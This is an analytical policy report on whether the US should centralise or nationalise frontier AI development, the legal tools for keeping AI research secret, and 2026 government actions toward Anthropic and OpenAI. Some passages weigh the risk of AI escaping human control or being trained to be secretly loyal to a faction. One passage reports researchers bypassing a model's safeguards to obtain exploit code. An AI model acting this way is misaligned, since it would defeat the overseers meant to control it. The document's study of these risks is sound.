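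Much of this is hard to check because Harris and Harris rely heavily on unnamed sources and blacked out parts of the published report, randomising the length of the gaps. They also cite public cases, such as a former Google engineer who took AI trade secrets to Chinese firms and Chinese hackers who obtained a Microsoft key to encrypted customer data. Those cases show that the companies are vulnerable, but they don't establish that China has penetrated every one of them. Harris and Harris leave open whether the government should nationalise the companies or hire them as contractors, and many of their recommendations would apply without any national project.

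By March 2026, during a dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, chief executives were discussing the idea of a government AI project. Futurism reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI said it had long seemed to him that it "might be better" for artificial general intelligence to be a government project. He added that he didn't know, and that it "doesn't seem super likely on the current trajectory". Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, warned that if Silicon Valley took everyone's office jobs and also refused to help the military, the government would nationalise its technology. Karp presented nationalisation as an outcome to avoid. Altman's remark is weak evidence that he wants a government project, since he doubted that one would happen, and the journalist Casey Newton took him to be against nationalisation, at least for now.

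### Public ownership with other aims

Later in 2026 politicians began to propose that the state own part of the AI industry, for reasons that had little to do with espionage. Senator Bernie Sanders wanted the largest AI companies to pay a one-time 50% tax in shares, so that the public would benefit from the wealth they create. Days later President Trump said his team would look into a public ownership stake (Buntz, 2026, *Trump's AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*). Sanders's plan would give the government voting shares, board seats and the power to block decisions it considers bad for citizens. The government could use that power to make a company publish more or less about its research, so public ownership doesn't in itself lead to secrecy.

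The journalist Spencer Ackerman went further in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, published on 30 October 2026, where he called AI a weapon of mass destruction that the country can't leave to "oligarchs". So many readers took this for a plan to bail out the companies that he published a clarification, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, three days later. In it, Ackerman (2026) explains that he had not known that France paid its industrialists large sums for the companies it nationalised in the 1980s. He wants the owners of AI companies to get nothing. He calls this a question of sovereignty and thinks the Defense Production Act, the law used for the merger in *AI 2027*, could be used to do it.

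Ackerman and Aschenbrenner both compare AI to weapons of mass destruction, and both think private executives shouldn't control it. But Ackerman wants to protect people's jobs and freedom from the companies' owners, and he complains that almost nobody outside the companies can see what they are doing. He also objects to the industry embedding itself in the security state, which Aschenbrenner would put in charge. If a government seized the companies for Ackerman's reasons and then classified their research, it would not resolve much of his complaint.

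Free-market critics reject state control whatever its purpose. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management in the name of safety, security or jobs. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) points out that politicians once expected Facebook's dominance to last unless Washington stepped in, but teenagers lost interest in it. The comparison works well against a plan to share profits but less well against Aschenbrenner, who thinks the first company with superintelligence could use it to stay ahead for good, an advantage Facebook never had.

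### Why critics think the race would defeat itself

Katzke and Futerman start from the race advocates' own assumptions that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments know it. China and Russia would then see an American project as a threat to their survival. They might attack its data centres or chip factories before it finished, using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of avoiding a nuclear war.

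The United States could escape this danger in three ways, and Katzke and Futerman find a problem with each:

- Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence means. But then they wouldn't be racing, and the project would have lost its purpose.
- It might hide how far it had got. But foreign governments can watch data centres, electricity use, supply chains and the movements of researchers.
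- Its rivals might think they were winning. But then the race would be so close that the United States would have no time to spare for safety.

The assumption that superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage also implies that it would be harder to control. If AI improved gradually, other countries would keep up, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden jump, probably because AI has automated AI research. A sudden jump leaves the least time to work out how to control the result. Katzke and Futerman claim that anyone who expects a decisive advantage should therefore expect a higher risk of losing control, but they don't estimate how likely that loss is.

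This is a strong reply to the Commission, whose stated goal was to win a race. It is weaker against people who want a project mainly to prevent theft or to keep chief executives from holding too much power. The premise of a decisive advantage is also disputed. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. If he is right, rivals have less reason to attack an American project, but the United States also has less reason to start one.

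Rendall and colleagues are themselves unsure whether China would attack. Officials tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it's hard to imagine a country going to war with a nuclear power over what looks like harmless computing. But Rendall and colleagues also note that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would be more likely if an intelligence explosion were clearly under way.

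The broadest rejection comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone by default. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think that the US government may well pursue a national project, but that it is "unlikely to succeed at its stated goals and is very dangerous". They list seven ways it could fail:

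1. China overtakes the United States.
2. Terrorists or rogue states get hold of dangerous models.
3. The race leads to war.
4. Progress stalls for lack of chips or better methods.
5. The AI turns out to have goals of its own, and people lose control of it.
6. Even superintelligence doesn't yield a decisive advantage, for example because nuclear deterrence still works.
7. Someone inside the project uses it to seize power, or the government can't bring itself to use what it has built.

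Even if the project had a 90% chance of getting past each of the seven risks, it would get past all of them only about 48% of the time (0.9^7). The real numbers are unknown, and some failures are worse than others. A project meant only to stop theft, for example, could succeed without achieving military dominance.

Barnett and Scher compare the project with three alternatives. In one, countries jointly build the means to halt AI development and then use them. In another, the government leaves the companies mostly alone. In the third, countries slow one another's AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. "Lock-in" here means a bad state of affairs that nobody can undo, such as a permanent dictatorship.

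| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies left mostly alone | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

These ratings are Barnett and Scher's own judgement, but they show that the case against a government project does little to support private development. They rate private development as just as likely as a national project to end in a loss of control, and much more likely to put dangerous models in the wrong hands. They also grant that a national project would make it easier for a government to stop AI development later, because it would have fewer developers to deal with. They favour the international halt over both, though they concede that it would be difficult to achieve.

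### Is one project more secure?

A single guarded project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and American intelligence agencies would help to protect it. When several companies hold much the same secrets, those secrets are only as safe as they are at the most careless company. Forethought, a research group sceptical of centralisation, accepts in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) that, all else being equal, one project would be harder to steal from.

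Forethought doubts that all else would be equal, since a single national project would be a much more tempting target, and foreign spies might start earlier and try harder. The project could also have so many staff and buildings that spies would have more ways in than they had at the separate companies. And the government could provide or require strong security without merging the companies.

Whether centralisation would prevent the theft of models may depend on who the thief is. Better defences might be enough to keep out a terrorist group or a small state, but China has far greater means and would have more reason than ever to use them. Forethought therefore thinks centralisation is more likely to prevent dangerous models from spreading widely than to prevent theft by China, the kind of theft that worries Aschenbrenner most.

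Harris and Harris want the project, but they found security problems that a merger would not solve. American data centres depend on Chinese components that could hide means of surveillance or sabotage, and a national project that used these data centres would have the same weakness. Replacing the suppliers would take years. Many leading researchers are also Chinese nationals, whom Harris and Harris regard as a security risk, so strict vetting could exclude some of the project's best people. Katzke and Futerman add that the Soviet Union obtained key information from the Manhattan Project despite its secrecy.

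Other critics worry about what would happen if the security worked. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. States can already sabotage one another's AI projects, for example with cyberattacks. A government that knows its rivals could do this to any project aimed at dominance may decide not to start one. The three stress that they are describing incentives, not advocating attacks, just as analysts of nuclear deterrence weren't advocating nuclear war.

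This deterrence works only if rivals can see into a project and damage it. Barnett and Scher note that security would have to be good enough to keep models from terrorists, but poor enough for other major powers to follow progress and interrupt it. Aschenbrenner's guarded site would be designed to prevent both the spying and the sabotage. It is uncertain whether the deterrence exists at all, because experts disagree about whether cyberattacks could do enough damage, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be far more dangerous.

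Katzke and Futerman argue that a government project faces a dilemma over security. If spies can get in, rivals keep pace and the project gains no lead, but if spies are kept out, rivals may decide that only force can stop the project. Aschenbrenner recognises that the data centres would need protection from sabotage and attack, but he treats this as another job for the government, not as a reason to forgo the project.

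### Does it slow the race or speed it up?

American AI companies are racing one another, and the United States is racing China. Merging the companies' efforts into one project would mostly end the first race. Aschenbrenner thinks this matters for safety, because the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, and a company that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. Forethought thinks the benefit is real but smaller than it looks, because teams within one project might still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also gives companies reason to examine one another's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

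A merger could ease or intensify the race with China. Pooling all American chips could produce a longer lead and leave time for a pause, much as the merger in *AI 2027* makes up for a slower but safer model. But a large organisation may be slower and less inventive, and China might respond by centralising its own companies or blockading Taiwan. A government that had justified the project as a way to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop at the crucial moment, even with a longer lead. Forethought can't tell from theory which effects would be stronger, but its best guess is that the race would intensify.

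People also disagree about whether China is racing to build superintelligence. Harris and Harris say the race has already begun, and cite Chinese infrastructure investments of about $250 billion after adjusting for prices. Rendall and colleagues, writing 18 months later, think China doesn't yet appear determined to build superintelligence, and that the United States could provoke it into trying. Heavy spending on data centres fits both views, because a country would also build them to run ordinary AI products.

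Katzke and Futerman use game theory to argue that a race is avoidable. They think the two countries face a "trust dilemma", in which each prefers to hold back as long as it believes the other will. In their example, each country gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A country therefore does better by holding back if the other does too. In a prisoner's dilemma, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did.

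With their numbers, if the chance that the other country holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. A country therefore does better by holding back if it can trust the other to do the same with a probability above 1/9, or about 11%. If mutual restraint were worth 3 points instead of 10, that probability would have to be above 50%. The disagreement with race advocates is thus partly about how dangerous superintelligence is, because greater danger makes mutual restraint more valuable.

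The debate is also about what China would do if the United States stopped. Katzke and Futerman give an example of how a race can still seem rational. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of superintelligence if they build it, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they regard Chinese dominance as no better than a loss of control, they will build it, even though they know it could end humanity.

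Katzke and Futerman think inspections could provide the missing trust, because a superintelligence project would need huge data centres and would look different from civilian AI work. The second claim has become harder to defend, because the AI systems that now speed up research at OpenAI and Anthropic are coding agents similar to products the companies sell. They also run on the same kinds of chips, so an inspector could count the chips without knowing what they were used for.

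### Who could restrain it?

Aschenbrenner trusts the American constitution to keep a government project in check, as it has kept the military in check, and he relies on generals to refuse illegal orders. But he also points out that a chief executive planning a coup wouldn't need his staff, because AI would have replaced them. This counts against his own case, since an official in charge of the project wouldn't need staff either. Even Harris and Harris, who want a project, think traditional checks and balances "weren't designed for this". They call for new rules, like those for launching nuclear weapons, so that no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked.

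Katzke and Futerman warn that the advantage the project is supposed to provide is itself dangerous, because an AI that could defeat the Chinese military would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of the United States. A race makes this worse, because the project would have to work fast and in secret, leaving little time or information for political oversight. They think an American project could destroy liberal democracy at home, even though the usual argument for beating China is that liberal democracy must not lose to authoritarianism.

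Separate companies might be just as hard to restrain. Aschenbrenner's worry about an all-powerful chief executive applies to whichever company pulls ahead. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that in a fast enough intelligence explosion, the first project to succeed would decide what happened next for the whole world, including whether to share its power. If one company is going to win outright, putting the government in charge changes who holds the power more than how concentrated it is.

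If several companies would otherwise have similarly capable AI, a merger removes expert rivals who have a reason to expose misconduct, as it does in *AI 2027*. Competitors also sell their best models to keep customers, which gives the rest of society some of the same capabilities. Forethought thinks a single project could more easily keep its strongest systems to itself, and that someone could more easily train those systems to be secretly loyal to one person or faction.

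A well-designed project could reproduce some of these checks, for example by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, or by restricting its right to lobby politicians. But these rules would be policies that the government could later abandon, whereas a company that stops selling good products loses its customers. Forethought asked what would stop a project from ignoring its rules once it was powerful enough, and had seen no plan that came close to an answer. This is the main reason it tentatively concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad".

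That verdict partly depends on how Forethought weighs the danger of AI escaping human control against the danger of concentrated power. Someone who thinks escape is very likely might accept more concentrated power in exchange for fewer projects taking that risk. *AI centralization and the one ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against a single project, concedes that separate developers may find it harder to agree on high safety standards. Aschenbrenner calls the project inevitable but leaves open whether it will be good, and says that "scarcely any attention" has gone into how its checks and chain of command would work.

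## Which legal powers could the US government use to keep AI research secret?

No US law lets an official declare a private company's AI research secret just because it is dangerous. To do so, officials would have to stretch laws written for factories, patents, exports and nuclear weapons, or get the company to agree. Some of these laws could slow a company down or bar its foreign staff from the research, but none clearly lets officials stop a company from disclosing its research if it challenges them in court.

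### The Defense Production Act

In *AI 2027*, the president uses the Defense Production Act of 1950 to shut down rival AI projects. Title I of the act lets the president make companies accept government contracts for materials and services and fill them ahead of other orders. He can do this whenever he "deems" it necessary or appropriate for national defence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

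Title I also covers allocation, which means deciding who gets a scarce material. Before controlling how the civilian market distributes a material, the president must find that it is scarce and essential to defence, and that the government can't otherwise meet its defence needs without seriously disrupting civilian supply. AI chips might qualify, but a research result is harder to describe as a scarce material.

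A priority contract could give the government priority access to a company's model, engineers or computing time. Lawyers disagree about whether it could also force a company to build something it doesn't already offer, such as a model without its usual safeguards. But it wouldn't forbid the company to publish a paper, talk to journalists or sell its remaining capacity. Officials might still keep a new model from the public by ordering so much computing time that the company had too little left to offer it, though nobody has tried this with an AI company.

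The Act also lets officials demand information from companies. President Biden used this power in a 2023 executive order that made developers of the largest models report their training runs and safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The power helps the government learn about secret research, but it doesn't keep anyone else from learning about it.

The other provision lets companies make "voluntary agreements" with the government and one another, with some protection from antitrust law. CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing* reports that the administration invoked it in 2026 to bring arms makers together over munitions shortages. AI companies could use the same provision to agree on common security rules, perhaps including what to leave unpublished, but a company that objected could stay out.

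The compulsory powers in the Defense Production Act were almost certainly in force at the start of December 2026, but they lapse on 11 December unless Congress renews them. Most of the Act was due to expire on 30 September. An August draft of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026) moved the date to 11 December, and a temporary funding law that runs to the same day took effect in early September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Trump then invoked the Act for oil production on 22 October (The Straits Times, *Trump invokes Cold War-era Defense Production Act for oil production, refining*). The section on voluntary agreements is one of a few that never expire (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025).

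A House bill would extend the Act to 2031 but allow priority contracts only in a declared national emergency, natural disaster or public health emergency. A committee approved it 41–0 in April. Presidents can declare national emergencies themselves, so the change would restrain them less than it seems to.

### Classification and the nuclear exception

Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, sets the rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it, produced it, or had it produced. Its release must also be likely to damage national security, and it must belong to one of several listed categories. One of these is scientific and technological matters relating to national security, which would easily include AI research.

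Because of the ownership condition, officials can't classify the results of research that a company does with its own money and staff, even after the company has briefed them. They can classify their own notes of the briefing and the results of a government institute's tests of the company's model. The company could then be free to describe its model while the government's assessment of it stayed secret.

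A president can rewrite an executive order without Congress, but these orders bind federal agencies and the people who have agreed to work under their rules. The president would need a statute to classify the private work of a company that has made no such agreement.

The Atomic Energy Act restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of materials such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of these materials to generate energy. This information is "born secret", which means it is restricted from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen who has never dealt with the government. If an AI model worked out a new warhead design, the Act would probably cover the design. It wouldn't cover the model's training method or its skill at AI research, because neither is nuclear data.

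Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would have to decide what the law covered. Few people outside government need to know how to build a warhead, while the methods that speed up AI research are mostly general mathematics and software, and many are also used in commercial products.

### Patents and exports

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can force a private inventor to keep an invention secret. When someone applies for a patent, defence agencies may inspect the application, and the Patent Office can order secrecy for a year at a time. The inventor can claim compensation, but anyone who breaks the order faces up to two years in prison. The Patent Office can issue these orders only if someone applies for a patent, though, and AI companies tend to protect their best training methods as trade secrets instead.

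Export controls give the Commerce Department broader power. It can require a licence before a company sends a listed technology abroad. It also treats sharing the technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States as an export to that person's country, unless the person is a permanent resident or has refugee protection. A company with many foreign researchers might therefore have to exclude some of them from its most important project. The department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without announcing a general rule.

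In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licences to export the weights of the most capable unreleased models. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind the rule. If the rule were revived, a company could still sell access to Americans, brief Congress or invite American evaluators in. The export regulations also exempt published technology, so a company could free itself from the controls by publishing, but that would reveal its methods to every competitor.

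### What free speech protects

If these laws fail, the government can ask a court to forbid publication. Judges are very reluctant to do this because the First Amendment protects especially strongly against censorship before publication. The best-known exception is *United States v. Progressive* (1979).

The journalist Howard Morland wrote an article for *The Progressive*, a small Wisconsin magazine, explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. He had no security clearance and pieced the design together from public sources, interviews and visits to nuclear facilities. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, and in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the technical parts. Warren accepted that the article wasn't a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner, and he didn't want to risk a mistake that could end in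 nuclear war.

The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in Madison printed a letter in which another amateur researcher gave much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the article appeared in the November issue.

The injunction lasted about six months, and no higher court ever approved it. The government won it with a statute written for the purpose, in a case about the most destructive weapon in existence. In 1971 the government had no such statute, and the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Some of the justices in the majority stressed that Congress had not authorised such a ban. Justice Stewart wanted proof of direct, immediate and irreparable harm.

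A company that wanted to publish its AI research would be in a similar position to the newspapers, because no statute forbids publication. The government would have to persuade a judge that the harm was close and specific. It might succeed if the research included a recipe for a pathogen. A claim that the paper would help China catch up by a few months looks weaker, because many other things could also speed China up.

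Releasing a model is less clearly protected than publishing a paper. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but no court has settled whether it protects model weights, which are long lists of numbers that people can't read the way they read code. Congress might therefore be able to require a licence before a company releases a powerful model, much as it does for medicines, but it hasn't passed such a law.

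### Contracts and clearances

If a company signs a contract with the government, the government can gain most of the secrecy powers that these laws don't provide. Research done under a classified contract is produced for the government, so Executive Order 13526 applies to it. A standard Pentagon clause also forbids contractors to release unclassified information about a contract or any related programme without written approval. The clause exempts basic research and information that is already public.

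Employees who receive a clearance sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court enforced such an agreement against Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer who had published a book without submitting it for the review he had promised. The Court let the government take his profits, even though the government didn't claim that the book contained classified information. Courts can thus enforce a secrecy agreement in cases where they would probably not enforce an order against someone who hadn't signed one.

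A contract covers only the work and information it specifies, so officials who want it to cover more must negotiate new terms. Anthropic rejected such terms in 2026.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is the nearest real test of what the government can do to an AI company that refuses its demands, although it concerned military use of the company's Claude models rather than secrecy. The military began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and Anthropic signed a $200 million contract that July. In September the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". According to Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal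 autonomous warfare.

In late February 2026, just before the United States went to war with Iran, the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic give up the last two limits, and to label the company a supply-chain risk. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because the Pentagon was treating Claude as both essential to defence and a danger. He said the company "cannot in good conscience accede to" the demand, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*.

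The Pentagon applied the label but did not use the Act, so no court has decided whether the Act could force a company to change its model. On 4 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth sent Anthropic two notices under different procurement laws. The label bars defence contractors from using Claude in their Pentagon work. The government had traditionally kept it for companies linked to foreign adversaries.

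Anthropic challenged each notice in a different court and got opposite results. In August, Judge Rita Lin in California struck down one notice as "unlawful retaliation" for the company's criticism of the government. She found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from doing military work. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented.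 She didn't think the law was meant for "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (Formosa Deportiva, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*).

Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor. It also says the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business (CNA, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). On 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured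 the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court announces its decision, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but the ruling doesn't bar other federal agencies from using it.

The label would be a poor way to enforce secrecy, because it takes away a company's military business, including the contract officials could have used to demand secrecy. The appeals court's reasoning also doesn't fit a company that merely publishes its research, because publishing doesn't alter the product the military uses. If officials punished a company for publishing, the company could make the same retaliation argument that won in California.

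### One model, two responses

Suppose an AI company finishes a model that triples the speed of the company's algorithmic progress. Officials want the company to use the model only internally and to say nothing about what it can do. The company sells an older model to the Pentagon but built the new one with its own money.

If the company agrees, officials can add the new model to its existing government contract. The company then does its further work on the model for the government, so officials can classify that work, and the staff apply for clearances. The company tells the public that the release is delayed, or says nothing. Nobody outside has to approve this, and few people would know enough to challenge it in court.

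The same tools do much less if the company refuses and sues:

| Tool | If the company agrees | If the company sues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Contract and clearances | Officials can classify new work, and staff owe secrecy for life | Officials can end the contract but can't impose new terms |
| Defense Production Act | Rival companies can coordinate what they withhold | The government can claim computing time but can't ban publication |
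| Classification | Covers work done for the government | Covers only the government's own information, such as its test results |
| Export controls | The company excludes foreign staff and buyers | Much the same, but the company can still sell to Americans |
| Invention Secrecy Act | The company can apply for a patent and receive a secrecy order | The company doesn't apply |
| Court injunction | Not needed | Possible for a time, but no statute supports it |

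The company would probably win the right to publish in the end, but officials could still get much of what they wanted from the delay. If a judge stopped publication for six months, as in the *Progressive* case, and the model tripled the pace of research throughout, the company would make 18 months' worth of algorithmic progress before it could legally describe the model, and might by then have a much stronger one.

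### Is consent the likeliest route?

A contract is legally the easiest way for the government to impose secrecy. It needs no new statute and can avoid litigation, and the company may want to withhold its best model anyway to keep its lead. OpenBrain's secrecy grows this way in *AI 2027*, and that part of the scenario is legally plausible.

Anthropic rejected the government's terms despite having a large contract, but it would probably find secrecy easier to accept. The terms it rejected conflicted with limits on surveillance and weapons that it had defended in public, and it has already redacted METR's findings to avoid helping its competitors. The dispute also showed other companies what they could lose by refusing. A company that accepts secrecy terms for fear of losing billions has legally agreed to them, but with little real choice.

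Contracts work less well when several companies have similar models, because each company has to agree. If five companies each had an independent 80% chance of agreeing, all five would agree only about 33% of the time (0.8^5). In reality their decisions would affect one another, since a company might accept secrecy only if its rivals did too. A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act could help them coordinate. But if even one company kept releasing its models, the public would have a good idea of what the others were hiding.

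Officials might also prefer to give an order of doubtful legality and let the company sue. Anthropic waited more than five months for a ruling in its favor in California and more than six for one against it in Washington. A secrecy order might achieve its purpose sooner than that.

Under present law, the government would most likely use contracts to keep AI research secret, and these require the developer's consent. A new law could make that consent unnecessary. Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946, a year after the bombing of Hiroshima, and it could pass a similar law after a disaster involving AI.

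## How do events up to late 2026 compare with the scenarios?

In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's newest models, seven months before OpenBrain begins to withhold its best model in *AI 2027*. The order lasted only 18 days, and Anthropic announced it within hours. Most steps in the scenarios come in 2027 or later, so it is too early to confirm or refute the scenarios. But events so far can show whether companies and officials have started to move in the predicted direction.

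### How far behind the story is

Kokotajlo and colleagues graded their own forecasts for 2025 and found that AI capabilities had progressed at about 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. They later thought the figure was "more like 75%", but neither number measures secrecy.

The grades still help to estimate when secrecy would begin. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 in January 2027, 21 months after the scenario was published. If all events slowed proportionally, that step would come after 28 months (August 2027) at 75% of the scenario's pace, or after 32 months (December 2027) at 65%. It will therefore be only weak evidence against the scenario if no company has withheld its best model by the spring of 2027.

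Government involvement doesn't have to advance at the same pace as the technology, however, and in 2026 it came earlier than in *AI 2027*. Officials in that scenario become seriously interested in February 2027, mainly because of Agent-2's hacking skills. Actual officials took notice of a model with similar skills in April 2026.

### Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview

That model was Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to the model so that they could repair their systems. The company wrote in an announcement, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, "We do not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available". It hoped to release equally capable models once it had better safeguards.

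Anthropic made this decision itself and gave the same kind of reason as OpenBrain does for Agent-2. But unlike OpenBrain, which keeps Agent-2's abilities secret, Anthropic described those of Mythos Preview in a detailed public system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. It also briefed the government, according to the Bloomberg editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (2026).

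In mid-April the administration was seeking wider use of Mythos for itself, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But around the end of the month, the White House told Anthropic that it opposed a plan to give about 70 more companies access, which would have brought the total to roughly 120. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that an anonymous official raised concerns about security and computing power. Because the White House objected without issuing an order, this informal pressure is hard to place on the five-degree scale.

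Anthropic soon made this level of capability publicly available, releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the more restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. On 26 June, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) claimed that the company's new model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, while generating about a third as much text.

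If OpenAI's own test results are right, a competitor matched the withheld model in less than three months. No company in 2026 seemed to have the half-year lead that lets OpenBrain withhold Agent-2, at least among the models outsiders knew about.

### The government suspends Claude Fable 5

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its section on new models set up a voluntary scheme for testing them before release, and explicitly did not authorise any mandatory licence for developing or releasing AI.

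Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a different power to take two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, off the market. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes a letter that cited national security without giving details and barred all foreign nationals from accessing the models, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

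The letter didn't mention American customers, but they lost access too. Anthropic couldn't reliably check people's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Export controls can therefore work as a complete ban on an online service with hundreds of millions of users, at least until the company can verify who its users are.

The evidence that the government made this decision is unusually good. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the letter to reporters. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reproduces a post that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote when the department lifted the controls, in which he said his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5.

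It is harder to tell whether the order was justified. Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this was routine defensive work, because several weaker models, including some from competitors, could find the same flaws. In FOX Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem and said that its dealings with the administration had created a lack of trust. These accounts don't quite contradict each other, since the problem could have been minor and Anthropic's response still poor.

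Anthropic complied but objected. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by law. It also trained a new safety filter that blocks the Amazon researchers' technique in more than 99% of cases but refuses harmless requests more often.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. In a letter described by the German broadcaster DW, Lutnick listed what the company had agreed to do:

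- detect and deal with security risks proactively
- cooperate with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models
- report malicious activity to the government.

He added that the department could bring the restrictions back if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed. This may matter more than the 18 days, because it gives officials continuing influence over models Anthropic hasn't built yet. Anthropic also promised to give officials earlier access to important new models and to show them its reports on misuse before publishing them.

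The order resembles the May 2027 clearance rule in *AI 2027*, which removes some non-American employees from the project. Neither measure stops a company from using its models for research. Anthropic's American staff could have kept working with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 while the public had neither. An order that bans sales but allows internal deployment therefore widens the gap between the models a company has and the models outsiders can examine.

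### OpenAI accepts a request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before its planned release. In late June the administration asked OpenAI to start with a small group of customers, and the company agreed. About 20 partners received the model at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

OpenAI described the arrangement differently in public and to its staff. Its announcement mentioned "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government", which sounds as if OpenAI chose the partners and then told officials. According to the technology news site The Decoder, chief executive Sam Altman wrote in a memo to employees that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis". The memo suggests a much larger role for the government, and it is probably the more candid account,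 since Altman had less reason to make the arrangement sound good to his own staff.

Fortune (2026) contrasts OpenAI's restraint, which the company called voluntary, with Anthropic's situation. OpenAI had just seen what the government could do to a competitor, so it had good reason not to refuse. But fear of a similar order can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before Anthropic shut off its models, according to a source cited in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

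The company said publicly that this sort of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from the people who need them. In July it prepared to release GPT-5.6 to the public, DW reported. The restriction lasted only weeks, but during that time officials could decide which individual customers received a commercial product, and no law or contract is known to have given them that power.

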